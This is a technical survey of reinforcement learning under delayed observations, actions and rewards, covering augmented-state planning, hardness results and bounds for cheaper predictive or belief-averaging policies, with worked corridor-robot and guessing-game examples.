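# Delayed Markov decision processes: learning and acting when observations, actions or feedback arrive late

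## What a delay is in a decision process, and which kinds there are

A delayed Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions while part of its interaction with the world is delayed. The agent may learn the state of the world late, its actions may take effect late, or it may receive the score for an action late. Such delays occur in robots, control over a network and automated trading. Liotet's doctoral thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds an example from the human body, where information about motion takes about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye's receptors to the higher visual areas of the brain. A supervisor's approval can also be late in this sense if the situation changes before it arrives.

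### The model without delay

The ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the world moves at random to a next state. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of numbered cells. The state is the cell the robot is in, and the actions are "left" and "right". The transition probabilities might be 0.9 for moving one cell as commanded and 0.1 for the wheels slipping and the robot staying where it is. The reward is 1 for each step at the charging dock and 0 elsewhere.

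The process is "Markov" because the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. How the robot reached cell 5 doesn't affect where its next action takes it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because of the Markov property, a policy that uses only the current state (and the time step, if the number of steps is limited) can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from starting in a given state and following that policy. The total may cover a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Alternatively, the process runs forever and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ).

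When all the probabilities and rewards are known, finding the best policy is a computation called planning. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without this knowledge and must learn a good policy from the states and rewards that follow its actions. It has to try actions whose effects it does not know, which often lowers its reward, while also using the actions it has already found to work well. Much of the theory measures the agent's regret over many episodes, or repeated runs of the same task. Regret is the total reward the agent loses over these episodes compared with a specified best policy.

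### Late states, late actions and late rewards

All of this assumes that the agent sees the current state immediately and that its action takes effect immediately. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) adds up the time to collect and transmit an observation, the time to compute an action, and the time to send that action to the machine and apply it, then rounds the total up to whole steps. For example, if these take 12, 9 and 14 milliseconds and the machine takes a step every 20 milliseconds, the delay is two steps. Such a delay matters for a moving robot, whose state keeps changing in the meantime, but does no harm if the state stays the same. Liotet gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that took more than 30 seconds over its first move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It lost only time on its clock, because a Go board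 does not change while a player thinks.

*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Under an observation delay of d steps, the agent at step t sees the state from step t − d. Under an action delay, the action the agent selects at step t takes effect at step t + d. Under a reward delay, the agent receives the reward for an action some steps after earning it.

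The table below shows each kind of delay over six steps with d = 2. The observation column is a worked example from *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Jamieson, 2026), in which the agent sees the first state immediately. Here s₃ is the state at step 3, a₃ is the action the agent chooses at that step, and r₃ is the reward it earns there. Pending actions are those the agent has chosen but whose effects it has not yet observed. Under action delay, none of the agent's chosen actions takes effect in the first two steps, so the queue starts with two filler actions, f₁ and f₂.

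| Step | Observation delay | Action delay | Reward delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last saw s₁; nothing pending | sees s₁; f₁, f₂ pending | sees s₁; no reward yet |
| 2 | last saw s₁; a₁ pending | sees s₂; f₂, a₁ pending | sees s₂; no reward yet |
| 3 | last saw s₁; a₁, a₂ pending | sees s₃; a₁, a₂ pending | sees s₃; has r₁ |
| 4 | last saw s₂; a₂, a₃ pending | sees s₄; a₂, a₃ pending | sees s₄; has r₁, r₂ |
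| 5 | last saw s₃; a₃, a₄ pending | sees s₅; a₃, a₄ pending | sees s₅; has r₁ to r₃ |
| 6 | last saw s₄; a₄, a₅ pending | sees s₆; a₄, a₅ pending | sees s₆; has r₁ to r₄ |

At step 4, an agent with late observations knows the state from two steps ago, s₂, and the actions it has taken since, a₂ and a₃. An agent with late actions sees the current state, s₄, but the action it picks now will take effect in s₆, after a₂ and a₃ have run. In both cases, two unknown transitions lie between the latest state the agent knows and the state its new action will act on. Sintes and colleagues prove, for single agents and for cooperating teams, that both delays give the agent the same information for each action, so the best achievable result is the same. The proof requires the opening actions to be based on the same initial information in both cases, a condition that arbitrary filler actions would violate.

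Reward delay is different because the agent still sees and acts on the current state. At step 4, it knows s₄ and lacks only r₃, the reward for its previous action. A trained policy chooses actions from states, so it does not need that reward. Liotet concludes that delayed rewards slow learning but usually do not affect final performance, as long as the agent can credit each reward to the right transition.

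Rewards that arrive before the states they belong to can also invalidate the model. If the corridor robot learns its position two steps late but receives its reward at once, it can tell from a reward of 1 that it is at the dock before it observes its position. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, rule this out by assuming that each reward arrives together with its state.

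### Random delays, timestamps and sparse rewards

A constant delay is the easiest to analyse because, after the initial delay, exactly one new state arrives at each step. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, trace this model to a 1972 paper by Brooks and Leondes. Delays in real networks are less regular. In a second example from Lee and Jamieson, s₂ arrives at step 3, nothing arrives at steps 4 and 5, and s₃ and s₄ both arrive at step 6. At step 5 the agent is using a state three steps old, with three actions pending. It also has a reason to count the steps since the last arrival, because a long gap changes the probability that the next state is about to arrive.

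Papers differ in how much disorder their models allow. Chen and colleagues allow at most one new state to arrive per step, in order, while Lee and Jamieson allow several at once. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows observations to arrive out of order. Chen and colleagues treat observations that never arrive as a separate problem, because an agent can collect late states after the episode ends and learn from them, but cannot recover lost ones. The delay can also depend on what the agent does. Liotet gives the example of a flying robot controlled over WiFi, whose lag may grow with its distance from the computer.

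Engineers can make a random delay constant by holding every action in a buffer until the longest possible delay, Dmax, has passed. The agent then knows exactly when each action will apply. Wikman and colleagues object that this is too conservative, and the objection is fair where long delays are rare. If most messages take one step and a few take ten, every action has to wait ten steps.

A timestamp on each observation lets the agent put late arrivals in order and work out how old they are. Without timestamps the delay is anonymous, and the agent cannot tell which of the states it has seen is the newest, or which past action earned the reward it just received. As of 2023, Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning research on anonymous observation or action delays, though there was some on anonymous rewards. Some uncertainty remains even with timestamps, because an action can get stuck on its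 way to the machine after the agent has chosen it. Wikman and colleagues therefore treat the delay as something the agent can learn only in hindsight.

People also use "delayed reward" to mean sparse reward, where most steps earn nothing and any reward arrives on time. In chess, for example, it is hard to score each move but simple to give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else at the end. With late reward, every step has its own well-defined score, which arrives after a delay. Liotet notes that the chess case can also be described as late reward, with all the scores held back until the last move. Sparse rewards pose a different practical difficulty, however, because the agent has to find, among long sequences of moves, the few that lead to any reward.

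Reward delays can last whole episodes. In the model of *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), the agent sees its states and actions during the episode, but the losses (negative rewards) arrive only at the end of a later episode, or never if the run stops first. The paper's analysis uses the total feedback delay, D_tot, which is the sum of the delays over the run, so one episode whose losses arrive 1,000 episodes late adds as much as 1,000 episodes whose losses each arrive one episode late. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing their problem with a related one in which the learner receives the whole record of an episode late. In that related problem, the policy still acts on the current state, and only the learner's data are old.

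### Why the last observation is not enough

Suppose the corridor robot has an observation delay of two steps and the agent last saw it in cell 5. If the pending actions are "right, right", the robot is now in cell 7 with probability 0.81, in cell 6 with probability 0.18 and still in cell 5 with probability 0.01. If they are "left, left", it is most likely in cell 3. The last observation is the same in both cases, but even if the agent now picks the same action, the reward and the next position will differ. The next observation will also differ, most likely showing cell 6 in the first case and cell 4 in the second. What happens next therefore depends on the history as well as on the last observed state, which violates the Markov property. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) accordingly classes delay as a structured form of partial observability,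 in which an agent has to infer the current state from incomplete or outdated information. Adding the pending actions to the last observed state restores the Markov property but makes the state space larger.

Learning algorithms that ignore the delay credit rewards to the wrong state. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, 2026) explains that the agent chooses its action from an old state, but the reward depends on that action and the current state. If the dock is in cell 7 and the agent last saw the robot in cell 5, it credits the reward it earns at the dock to cell 5. Another time, it sees the robot in cell 5 with different actions pending and gets no reward.

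### What old information is worth

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The world has two states and switches between them with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 for naming the current state correctly and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the state after d steps is the one the agent last saw. At d = 0, q is 1. One more step turns q into (1 − p)q + p(1 − q), because the world either was in that state and stayed, or was in the other and flipped. Subtract ½ from both sides and the rule becomes simple: each step multiplies the distance between q and ½ by 1 − 2p. After d steps, then, q = (1 + (1 − 2p)^d)/2. The agent should name the last state it saw if q is above ½ and the other state if q is below, so its best expected reward per step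 is

(1 + |1 − 2p|^d)/2.

Derman and colleagues state the result for action delay and for p between 0.5 and 1. They give it as a discounted total, which is this expression divided by 1 − γ.

For p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.90 at a delay of one step, 0.82 at two, 0.66 at five and 0.55 at ten. Blind guessing would earn 0.50. The numbers are the same for p = 0.9, although the world then changes at nine steps out of ten. At p = 0.5, a single step of delay makes the old state useless. At p = 1, the world flips at every step and the agent earns 1 at any delay, because it can name the old state if the delay is an even number of steps and the other state if it is odd. Old information therefore becomes useless only when the changes are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues make the same point for MDPs in general, because with deterministic transitions the agent can compute the present from the past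 and loses no value.

The perfect score at p = 1 depends on knowing the delay. If the delay is anonymous and as likely to be odd as even, the agent can only guess. When observations are late, the formula holds only if rewards are late too. If the agent learned immediately whether its last answer was right, it would know the state one step ago, and for p = 0.1 it could earn 0.90 however long the delay.

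When p = 0.1, the best policy without delay earns 1 per step (the undelayed optimum). With a delay of five steps, the best policy that uses only what the agent can know earns 0.66 per step (the delayed optimum), and more practice cannot recover the difference of 0.34. An agent that does not know p at the start loses further reward while it learns whether to name the state it last saw or the other one. Delay therefore raises the questions of how much value an agent loses because it does not know the present state, and how much harder it becomes to learn the best policy that remains possible.

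## Exact planning by keeping track of pending actions

When the delay is constant and the planner knows all the probabilities, it can rewrite the delayed problem as an ordinary MDP and solve that exactly. It does this by treating the last observed state and the list of pending actions as one larger state, the augmented state. For a delay of d steps this is

x = (s, a₁, a₂, …, a_d),

where s is the last observed state, a₁ is the oldest pending action and a_d is the newest. The drawback is that the number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay.

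Suppose the agent now chooses a new action a. The next state it observes, s′, has probability P(s′ | s, a₁), because a₁ is the action that acted on s. The agent then removes a₁ from the list and adds a at the end, so the next augmented state is

x′ = (s′, a₂, …, a_d, a).

In the corridor example with a delay of two steps, the robot was last seen in cell 5 with "right, right" pending. If it now chooses "left", the next augmented state is (6, right, left) with probability 0.9 and (5, right, left) with probability 0.1. The new "left" doesn't affect these probabilities, because it only affects transitions once it reaches the front of the list.

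This larger process has the Markov property. The probabilities for s′ depend only on s and a₁, and the agent already knows the rest of x′. States and actions from before s add no information about what comes next, so a policy that uses only x can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The value of the best policy satisfies the usual equation for an MDP,

V(x) = r(s, a₁) + γ max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′, a₂, …, a_d, a),

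where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Any standard planning method can solve it.

Brooks and Leondes (1972), in *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, analysed a lag of one step as an MDP. Liotet credits the general reduction to an MDP to a 1987 book by Dimitri Bertsekas for action delay, and to Altman and Nain (1992), in *Closed-loop control with delayed information*, for observation delay. Altman and Nain had high-speed data networks in mind. In their example, a controller sets the rate at which packets join a queue, using a slightly outdated queue length. The best policy switches rates when the last known length crosses a threshold, and the threshold depends on the controller's last action. This makes sense because a queue that has just been receiving packets at the high rate is probably longer than its last known length. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003),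 in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, then treated late observations, late actions and late costs together, for both constant and random delays.

### Two ways to count the reward

The equation above uses r(s, a₁), the reward for the last observed state and the action that acted on it. This reported reward is d steps old, and nothing the agent does now can change it. It may seem more natural to count the reward the agent can expect from its new action in the present, unseen state. For that the planner needs the belief b(z | x), which is the probability that the present state is z. With a delay of two steps,

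b(z | s, a₁, a₂) = Σ P(u | s, a₁) P(z | u, a₂),

where u runs over the states the world may have passed through on the way. Each further step of delay adds another sum of this kind. The expected reward for action a is then Σ b(z | x) r(z, a), summed over the possible present states z.

Both ways of counting lead to the same best policy. Let V be the discounted total of the expected rewards from the agent's own decisions. If the planner counts reported rewards instead, it first collects the rewards of the d actions that were already pending at the start. Call their discounted total C. After that it collects the same rewards as before, but each one d steps later, so the policy is worth

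C + γ^d V.

The agent's decisions cannot affect C, and γ^d is a positive constant, so the policy with the largest V is best under both counts. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht base their results on this observation. They state it in terms of costs, as the rule that a planner may count a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, as long as the planner discounts it correctly. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, a planner that counts reported rewards must keep counting for d steps after the last decision to include the final rewards.

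If the robot's dock is in cell 7, the augmented state (5, right, right) has a reported reward of 0, because cell 5 is not the dock. Its expected reward is 0.81, the probability that the robot is at the dock now. The observation of the present state arrives two steps later, and the reported reward is then 1 with probability 0.81. A learner can record reported rewards without a model of the world. Expected rewards link each action to its effect immediately, but computing them requires the belief.

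### Why observation and action delays add up

With an action delay of d steps, s is the current state, but the augmented state is again (s, a₁, …, a_d) and changes by the same rule. The same policy is therefore best for both delays, which agrees with the equivalence that Sintes and colleagues proved.

Suppose observations arrive o steps late and actions take effect e steps late. At step t, the agent knows the state from step t − o and is choosing the action that will act on the state at step t + e. There are o + e transitions in between, and the agent has already chosen the action for each. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht proved that adding these o + e actions to the state gives an ordinary MDP. For planning, only the total delay, o + e, matters. A robot arm whose camera is one step late and whose motors are two steps late poses the same planning problem as an arm with instant motors and a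 camera that is three steps late. Removing one step of delay from the camera therefore helps as much as removing one from the motors.

The equivalence fails if rewards arrive on time. Under action delay, the agent learns nothing new about the state from a prompt reward, because it already sees the state. Under observation delay, a reward of 1 shows that the corridor robot is at the dock. For the robot in (5, right, right), a reward of 0 rules out cell 7, which raises the probability of cell 6 from 0.18 to about 0.95 and that of cell 5 from 0.01 to about 0.05. An agent that plans from only the last observed state and the pending actions ignores this evidence and may do worse than it could. Adding the rewards received since s to the augmented state fixes this, but makes the state space even larger.

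A slow agent can also break the reduction. If computing an action takes longer than one step, the next observation arrives before the agent knows what its previous action will be, and the list of pending actions has a gap. If the agent waits for the missing action, the delay grows. Liotet assumes that choosing an action takes less than one step. Where it takes longer, Liotet suggests lengthening the steps by holding each action for several of the original steps.

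### Random delays, noise and networks

If the delay is random but never longer than Dmax, the list of pending actions varies in length. The agent also has to keep count of how long it has waited since the last observation arrived. Lee and Jamieson model the wait with a random gap, whose distribution may depend on the state and action. If k steps have passed without news, the probability that the next state arrives at the coming step is

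P(gap = k) / P(gap ≥ k).

Suppose the gap is 0 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. Just after an observation, another arrives at the next step with probability 0.9. But after one step without an observation, the agent knows that three more will follow, and it may prefer a more cautious action. In Lee and Jamieson's model, the last observed state, the pending actions and this count are enough for the best policy. At step 5 of their example with random delays, the agent's augmented state consists of s₂, the list (a₂, a₃, a₄) and a count of 2.

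Their model needs the count because the gap is hidden until it ends. If observations and actions both have random delays and the agent can see the current length of each delay, it can add both lengths to the state instead. Liotet describes a method that does this and points out that the lengths help the agent learn how the delays behave. They would be useless if the delays were constant.

When observations are noisy as well as late, the agent never learns exactly which state the world was in. Bander and White (1999), in *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations*, show that the planner can replace the last observed state with a probability distribution over the state d steps ago, and keep the list of actions since then. The possible distributions form a continuous range, so the planner can no longer list all the augmented states.

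In a network, one controller may receive reports from several machines with different delays, and one past state per machine may not be enough. *Information State for Markov Decision Processes with Network Delays* (Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith, 2008) gives formulas for how much history the controller needs. For example, suppose the level of an upstream reservoir affects a downstream one three steps later, and the controller receives the upstream level one step late and the downstream level two steps late. To work out what has happened downstream since the last report, it needs the upstream level from five steps ago. By the formulas, it should keep the five most recent upstream levels it has received, one downstream level, the last upstream action and the last two downstream actions. This length stays fixed as the system runs, so the controller can still plan over a finite set of states.

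### How large the augmented problem is

With S states, A actions and a constant delay d, there are S × A^d augmented states. For 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 10 steps, that is 100 × 4¹⁰ = 104,857,600. At eight bytes each, their values take about 840 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hold. Five more steps of delay multiply the number by 1,024, giving about 107 billion states and 860 gigabytes. If the delay is random with a maximum of 10 steps, the planner has to allow for every list length from 0 to 10, which makes 139,810,100 combinations of state and list before it adds the count of silent steps.

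Shorter steps also increase the number of lists, even if the physical delay stays the same. A delay of 100 milliseconds is five steps if the agent acts every 20 milliseconds, but 20 steps if it acts every 5 milliseconds. With four possible actions, this multiplies the number of lists by 4¹⁵, or about a billion.

Computing time grows with the table. Policy iteration is a standard planning method that alternates between computing the value of a policy and improving it. Derman and colleagues prove that on the augmented problem it can need a number of rounds proportional to S × A^d, and never needs more than about A times as many, ignoring a factor that depends on the discount. Each round also has to evaluate a policy on the whole table. In the experiments in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007), planning with augmented states became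 infeasible for delays of more than five steps. Computers are much faster now, but with four actions, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about five more steps of delay.

A smaller encoding may be possible when several lists of actions have the same effect, but even in a world with just two states, every list can have a different effect. Call the states 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that the world is in state 1. The action "halve" moves the world from state 1 to state 0 with probability ½ and leaves state 0 unchanged, so it halves q. The action "add" does the same with the two states swapped, so it halves q and then adds ½. If the world was last seen in state 0, the actions "add, halve, add" take q from 0 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. Every list of d actions leads to a different q, because the actions give the binary digits of q in reverse order. If the agent earns 1 whenever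 the world is in state 1, there are 2^d different expected rewards, so an ordinary MDP that reproduces them all needs at least 2^d states.

Walsh and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest MDP equivalent to a delayed MDP can need a number of states proportional to A^d. In an ordinary MDP with n states, an action can lead to at most n different probability distributions over the next state, one for each current state. In a delayed MDP, the same action can lead to a number of distributions that grows as A^d, depending on which actions are pending. No better algorithm could remove this requirement, because the state must hold enough information to distinguish these cases.

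### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

A planner might still find the best policy without writing out the augmented MDP, or it might settle for an approximation. In the two-state example, each action counts half as much towards q as the one after it, so a planner could ignore all but the last few actions and lose very little. Computational hardness results make it unlikely that either approach works quickly on every problem.

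The easiest case to understand is a delay as long as the task. After the start, the agent sees nothing until the task is over, so it has to commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance. With A actions and H steps, there are A^H possible sequences.

Such a task can encode 3-SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy all of m clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". In the corresponding delayed MDP, the environment first picks one clause at random. The agent then chooses a value for each variable in turn, while the state tracks whether the choices so far satisfy the clause. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if they do. This needs only about 2mn states and two actions. If the delay is n steps, the agent has to choose all n values before it sees which clause the environment picked. Its expected reward is the fraction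 of clauses that its choices satisfy, so the best possible value is 1 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

A fast planner for delayed MDPs could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in its size would give polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of problems where nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The only randomness in this delayed MDP is the choice of clause at the start, so one random transition is enough to make planning hard.

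Walsh and colleagues prove that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard by translating tasks without observations into delayed MDPs. They copy each state once for each time step and scale up later rewards to cancel the discount. A task with k steps and S states becomes a delayed MDP with a delay of k and k + kS + 1 states, so the translation takes little computation.

Approximation does not avoid the problem in general. *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* (Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko, 1996) showed that when the agent observes nothing, finding even a very weak approximation to the best strategy is NP-hard. Lee and Jamieson restate the result for tasks with n states and n steps, where it is NP-hard to tell whether the best value is 1 or less than e^(−√n). For n = 100, e^(−√n) is about 0.000045.

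The clause game suggests how such a wide gap can arise. Suppose the agent plays r rounds, each with a newly picked clause, and receives a reward only if it wins all of them. If the puzzle has a solution, the agent can use it in every round and is sure to get the reward. If there is no solution, any set of answers fails at least one of the m clauses, so the chance of winning every round is at most (1 − 1/m)^r, which is close to zero when r is large enough.

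These hardness results apply when the delay can grow with the size of the problem. If the delay is fixed at one or two steps, S × A^d is a polynomial in S and A, and exact planning is practical for moderate numbers of states and actions. The results also concern the worst case, and a particular robot or network may have a structure that makes planning much easier. Lee and Jamieson conclude that running time exponential in the delay is the best one can hope for, which goes a little further than NP-hardness. NP-hardness makes a polynomial-time method unlikely, but it doesn't show that the time has to grow as fast as A^d. Some algorithms for 3-SAT, for example, are much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, although they still take exponential time.

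### How much the best delayed policy can earn

If every action has a deterministic outcome, the agent can compute the present state and take the action that the best undelayed policy would take there. Walsh and colleagues prove that this solves the deterministic case exactly and in polynomial time. Provided the agent knows its starting state, it can do as well as the best undelayed agent from the moment its own actions take effect.

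With random transitions, the delayed agent has to pick one action for all the states it might be in, while an undelayed agent can pick a different action for each. Write Q(z, a) for the value of taking action a in state z and then following the best undelayed policy. The delayed agent can do no better than the left-hand side of

max_a Σ b(z | x) Q(z, a) ≤ Σ b(z | x) max_a Q(z, a),

and the right-hand side is what an undelayed agent could expect from the same situation. The two sides are equal if a single action is best in every state that the belief allows.

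Randomness doesn't always make delay reduce the reward an agent can earn. If the dock is at the right-hand end of the corridor and a robot that pushes against the wall stays where it is, "right" is always the best command, so the robot loses nothing by not knowing where it is, even if its wheels slip. If the dock is in the middle, the best command depends on which side of it the robot is on, and a slip that the robot has not yet observed can make it move the wrong way. In the two-state guessing game of Derman and colleagues, the agent needs a different answer in each state, so any uncertainty about the state lowers its expected reward.

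A shorter delay, however, never lowers the optimum. Bander and White proved this for discounted rewards, and showed that better observations never lower it either. Liotet describes the result as taken for granted but unproved, and gives a proof that also covers average reward and action delay. The idea is that an agent with a delay of two steps can ignore each observation until it is five steps old, then act as the best agent with a delay of five would. It can therefore earn at least as much reward, and may do better by using its observations sooner.

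The comparison is only fair if both agents start the same way. Liotet gives an example in which the reward is the agent's speed and the only possible action is to accelerate. A delayed agent has to begin with filler actions, which here can only be acceleration. By the time its own first choice takes effect, it is already moving fast, while an undelayed agent begins at speed 0. The delayed agent then seems to earn more, even if the rewards from the opening steps do not count. Liotet's theorem rules this out by requiring the same distribution of starting states, and of opening actions, in both problems. Without this precaution, an experiment that compares delays may partly measure differences in how the agents start.

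The difference between the two optima also measures the value of better equipment. Brooks and Leondes proposed using the loss in average reward per step to measure what an improved information system might be worth. Bander and White define the value of shortening a delay from k steps to k − 1, and show that as k grows without limit the problem becomes one with no observations. In the guessing game with p = 0.1, removing the last step of delay raises the reward per step by 0.10, while going from two steps to one raises it by 0.08. But the gains don't always change so smoothly. Suppose a coin lands at step 2 and the agent has to call it at step 5. The agent can only guess if the delay is four steps or more, and is always right if it is three or fewer, so cutting the delay from ten steps to four gains nothing, and all the benefit comes from cutting it to three.

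## What is proved about cheaper policies that predict the present or ignore the gap

Many practical methods avoid the augmented problem by first solving the problem without delay, which takes only S × A values, and then applying the solution to whatever the agent knows about the present. Control engineers have done something similar since 1957, when the Smith predictor was introduced. It uses a model of the process without its delay, so engineers can design the controller as if there were no delay. Liotet links the Smith predictor to the learning methods that predict the current state from the pending actions.

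A policy that uses only a prediction, or only the last observation, discards part of the augmented state. Liotet points out that this makes the problem partially observed again, so such a policy may do worse than the best delayed policy. The theorems mostly bound its loss relative to an undelayed policy. The delay makes some of that loss unavoidable, so a large loss doesn't mean that a better delayed policy exists.

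A lemma in Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, makes these comparisons easier. Let V(z) be the value of state z under some undelayed policy, the expert, and let Q(z, a) be the value of taking action a in z and following the expert afterwards. The difference V(z) − Q(z, a) is the cost of taking a there. If Ṽ(x) is the value of a delayed policy from augmented state x, the lemma gives

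Σ b(z | x) V(z) − Ṽ(x) = E[ Σ γ^t (V(z_t) − Q(z_t, a_t)) ],

where z_t and a_t are the true states and actions along the delayed agent's own path. The total loss is therefore the discounted sum of the costs of its individual actions. If each costs at most c on average, the agent loses at most c/(1 − γ).

### Acting on the most likely state

Walsh and colleagues proposed a method that predicts the current state by starting from the last observed state and taking the most likely next state under each pending action in turn. The agent then does what the best undelayed policy would do in the predicted state. If the corridor robot was last seen in cell 5 with "right, right" pending, it acts as if it were in cell 7, although the probability that it is there is only 0.81.

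Walsh and colleagues extended their exact result for deterministic transitions to mildly stochastic processes, in which every state and action has one next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Their bound is

γ ε Rmax / (1 − γ)²,

where Rmax is the largest possible reward per step. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.9 Rmax, compared with a largest possible value of 10 Rmax.

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because an unlikely transition can happen at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each one can lose all the remaining reward, which is up to Rmax/(1 − γ). As a share of the largest possible value, the bound is γε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, that is 9% for γ = 0.9 and 99% for γ = 0.99. For the corridor robot, whose wheels slip with probability 0.1, it is 90% at γ = 0.9.

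The formula contains no delay. Liotet and colleagues state the theorem as a comparison between a policy's value in the real process and its value in a deterministic approximation, where the most likely transition always happens. It therefore limits the error from planning with a simplified model. Liotet's thesis also describes it as a limit on how far the delayed policy falls below the undelayed one, but the two-state guessing game of Derman and colleagues contradicts this. If the world flips with probability 0.01 at each step and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9. Acting on the most likely state is the best delayed policy in this game, yet it loses 0.91 in total at a delay of ten steps and 3.18 at a delay of fifty.

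The lemma gives a bound that does include the delay. The predicted path is correct with probability at least (1 − ε)^d, so the prediction is wrong with probability at most dε. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, a wrong action costs at most Rmax/(1 − γ). An agent that takes the best undelayed action for its predicted state therefore loses at most

d ε Rmax / (1 − γ)²

compared with the undelayed optimum. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is Rmax at a delay of one step and 10 Rmax at ten steps, where it no longer rules anything out. The guessing game does far better than this worst case because a wrong answer there costs one reward and doesn't affect the future.

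Acting on a single prediction also means ignoring what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a robot is in front of a door with probability 0.6 and at the top of a staircase with probability 0.4. Driving forward earns 1 at the door and −10 at the stairs, while stopping earns 0. A robot that acts on the most likely state drives forward, for an expected reward of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4.

Predicting the average state can fail too. Derman and colleagues describe a position that tends to keep drifting in the direction it started, so after a long delay it is probably far to the left or far to the right. The average is in the middle, where the position almost never is. If one action earns a reward near the middle and another earns a reward far from it, an agent that relies on the average picks the wrong one. Yao, Florescu and Lee, in *Control in Stochastic Environment with Delays*, replace this kind of deterministic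 planning with stochastic planning, which also lets the agent account for risk. Their formulation still recovers the optimal policy when transitions are deterministic.

### Averaging over the possible states

Agarwal and Aggarwal (2020), in *Blind Decision Making*, keep the whole belief and choose the action with the highest average value,

max_a Σ b(z | x) Q*(z, a),

where Q* is the value under the best undelayed policy. At the door or staircase, this agent stops. It is also much cheaper than exact planning. With 100 states and a delay of ten steps, computing the belief takes at most about 100,000 multiplications per decision, whereas the augmented problem has about 105 million states.

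The weakness is that Q* assumes the agent will see the state at every later step. Agarwal and Aggarwal acknowledge that their policy assumes the agent will know the next state. Under a longer delay, this assumption can lead the agent into situations where it needs information it will not have.

Suppose a coin lands at step 2 and then stays as it fell. At step 2 the agent can take a certain reward of 0.8 and stop, or it can go on to step 3 and call the coin, earning 1 if it is right. An agent that sees the coin earns 1 by going on, whether the coin shows heads or tails. The average of Q* for going on is therefore 1, and the agent goes on. But with an observation delay of two steps, it still hasn't seen the coin at step 3, so it can only guess and earns 0.5 on average. The delayed optimum is to take the 0.8. (With a delay of one step, the agent would see the coin in time and going on would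 be right.)

Agarwal and Aggarwal prove that their policy's value is at least

Σ b(z | x) V*(z) − (1 − 1/A) Rmax / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. The proof starts from a fact about a single decision. If values are not negative, the action with the best average value earns at least 1/A of what an agent that saw the state could expect. This is the best possible guarantee for one decision, because an agent that has to guess one of A equally likely answers is right once in A times. The proof then allows the agent to lose the remaining share of all future value at every step, and adds these losses up.

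The theorem's bound on the loss is too loose to be useful at ordinary discount factors. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is 50 Rmax, although no policy can earn more than 10 Rmax. Whenever there are at least two actions and γ is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least the largest possible value. It also doesn't shrink as the delay gets shorter or the transitions become more predictable. With no delay, the policy is optimal, but the bound in the same example is still 50 Rmax.

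Replacing Q* with values that account for the delay would fix the coin example, but the belief about the present can still omit information the agent needs. Liotet proves this with a process in which the delay is two steps and the agent may have reached the present by either of two equally likely routes. On both routes, it is in one of two states with probability ½ each. On the first route, the random transition happened early, so the next observation will reveal which state it was. On the second, the transition happened late, so the next observation will not reveal the state. The agent has two decisions left. The table gives its expected reward for each first action, followed by the best second choice it can make.

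| First action | Next observation reveals the state | Next observation does not help |
|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 10 |
| b | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The agent can tell from its pending actions which route it took, so it can choose action a on the first route and action b on the second, for an average of 13.75. A policy that uses only the belief has to make the same choice on both routes and earns 12.5. Such policies earn less here because the belief describes where the agent may be now, but not when it will find out where it is.

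### Imitating an expert that sees the present

Liotet and colleagues train a delayed agent to copy an undelayed expert. Late states arrive eventually, so the training data can pair each augmented state with the action the expert would have taken in the state the agent was really in. A perfect imitator chooses each action with probability

Σ b(z | x) π(a | z),

where π(a | z) is the probability that the expert takes a in state z. It averages the expert's choices and ignores how much each is worth. If the expert would drive forward at the door and stop at the stairs, the imitator drives forward with probability 0.6. Training with squared error produces the average command instead. If the expert would steer left around an obstacle from one possible state and right from another, the average may be to drive straight into it.

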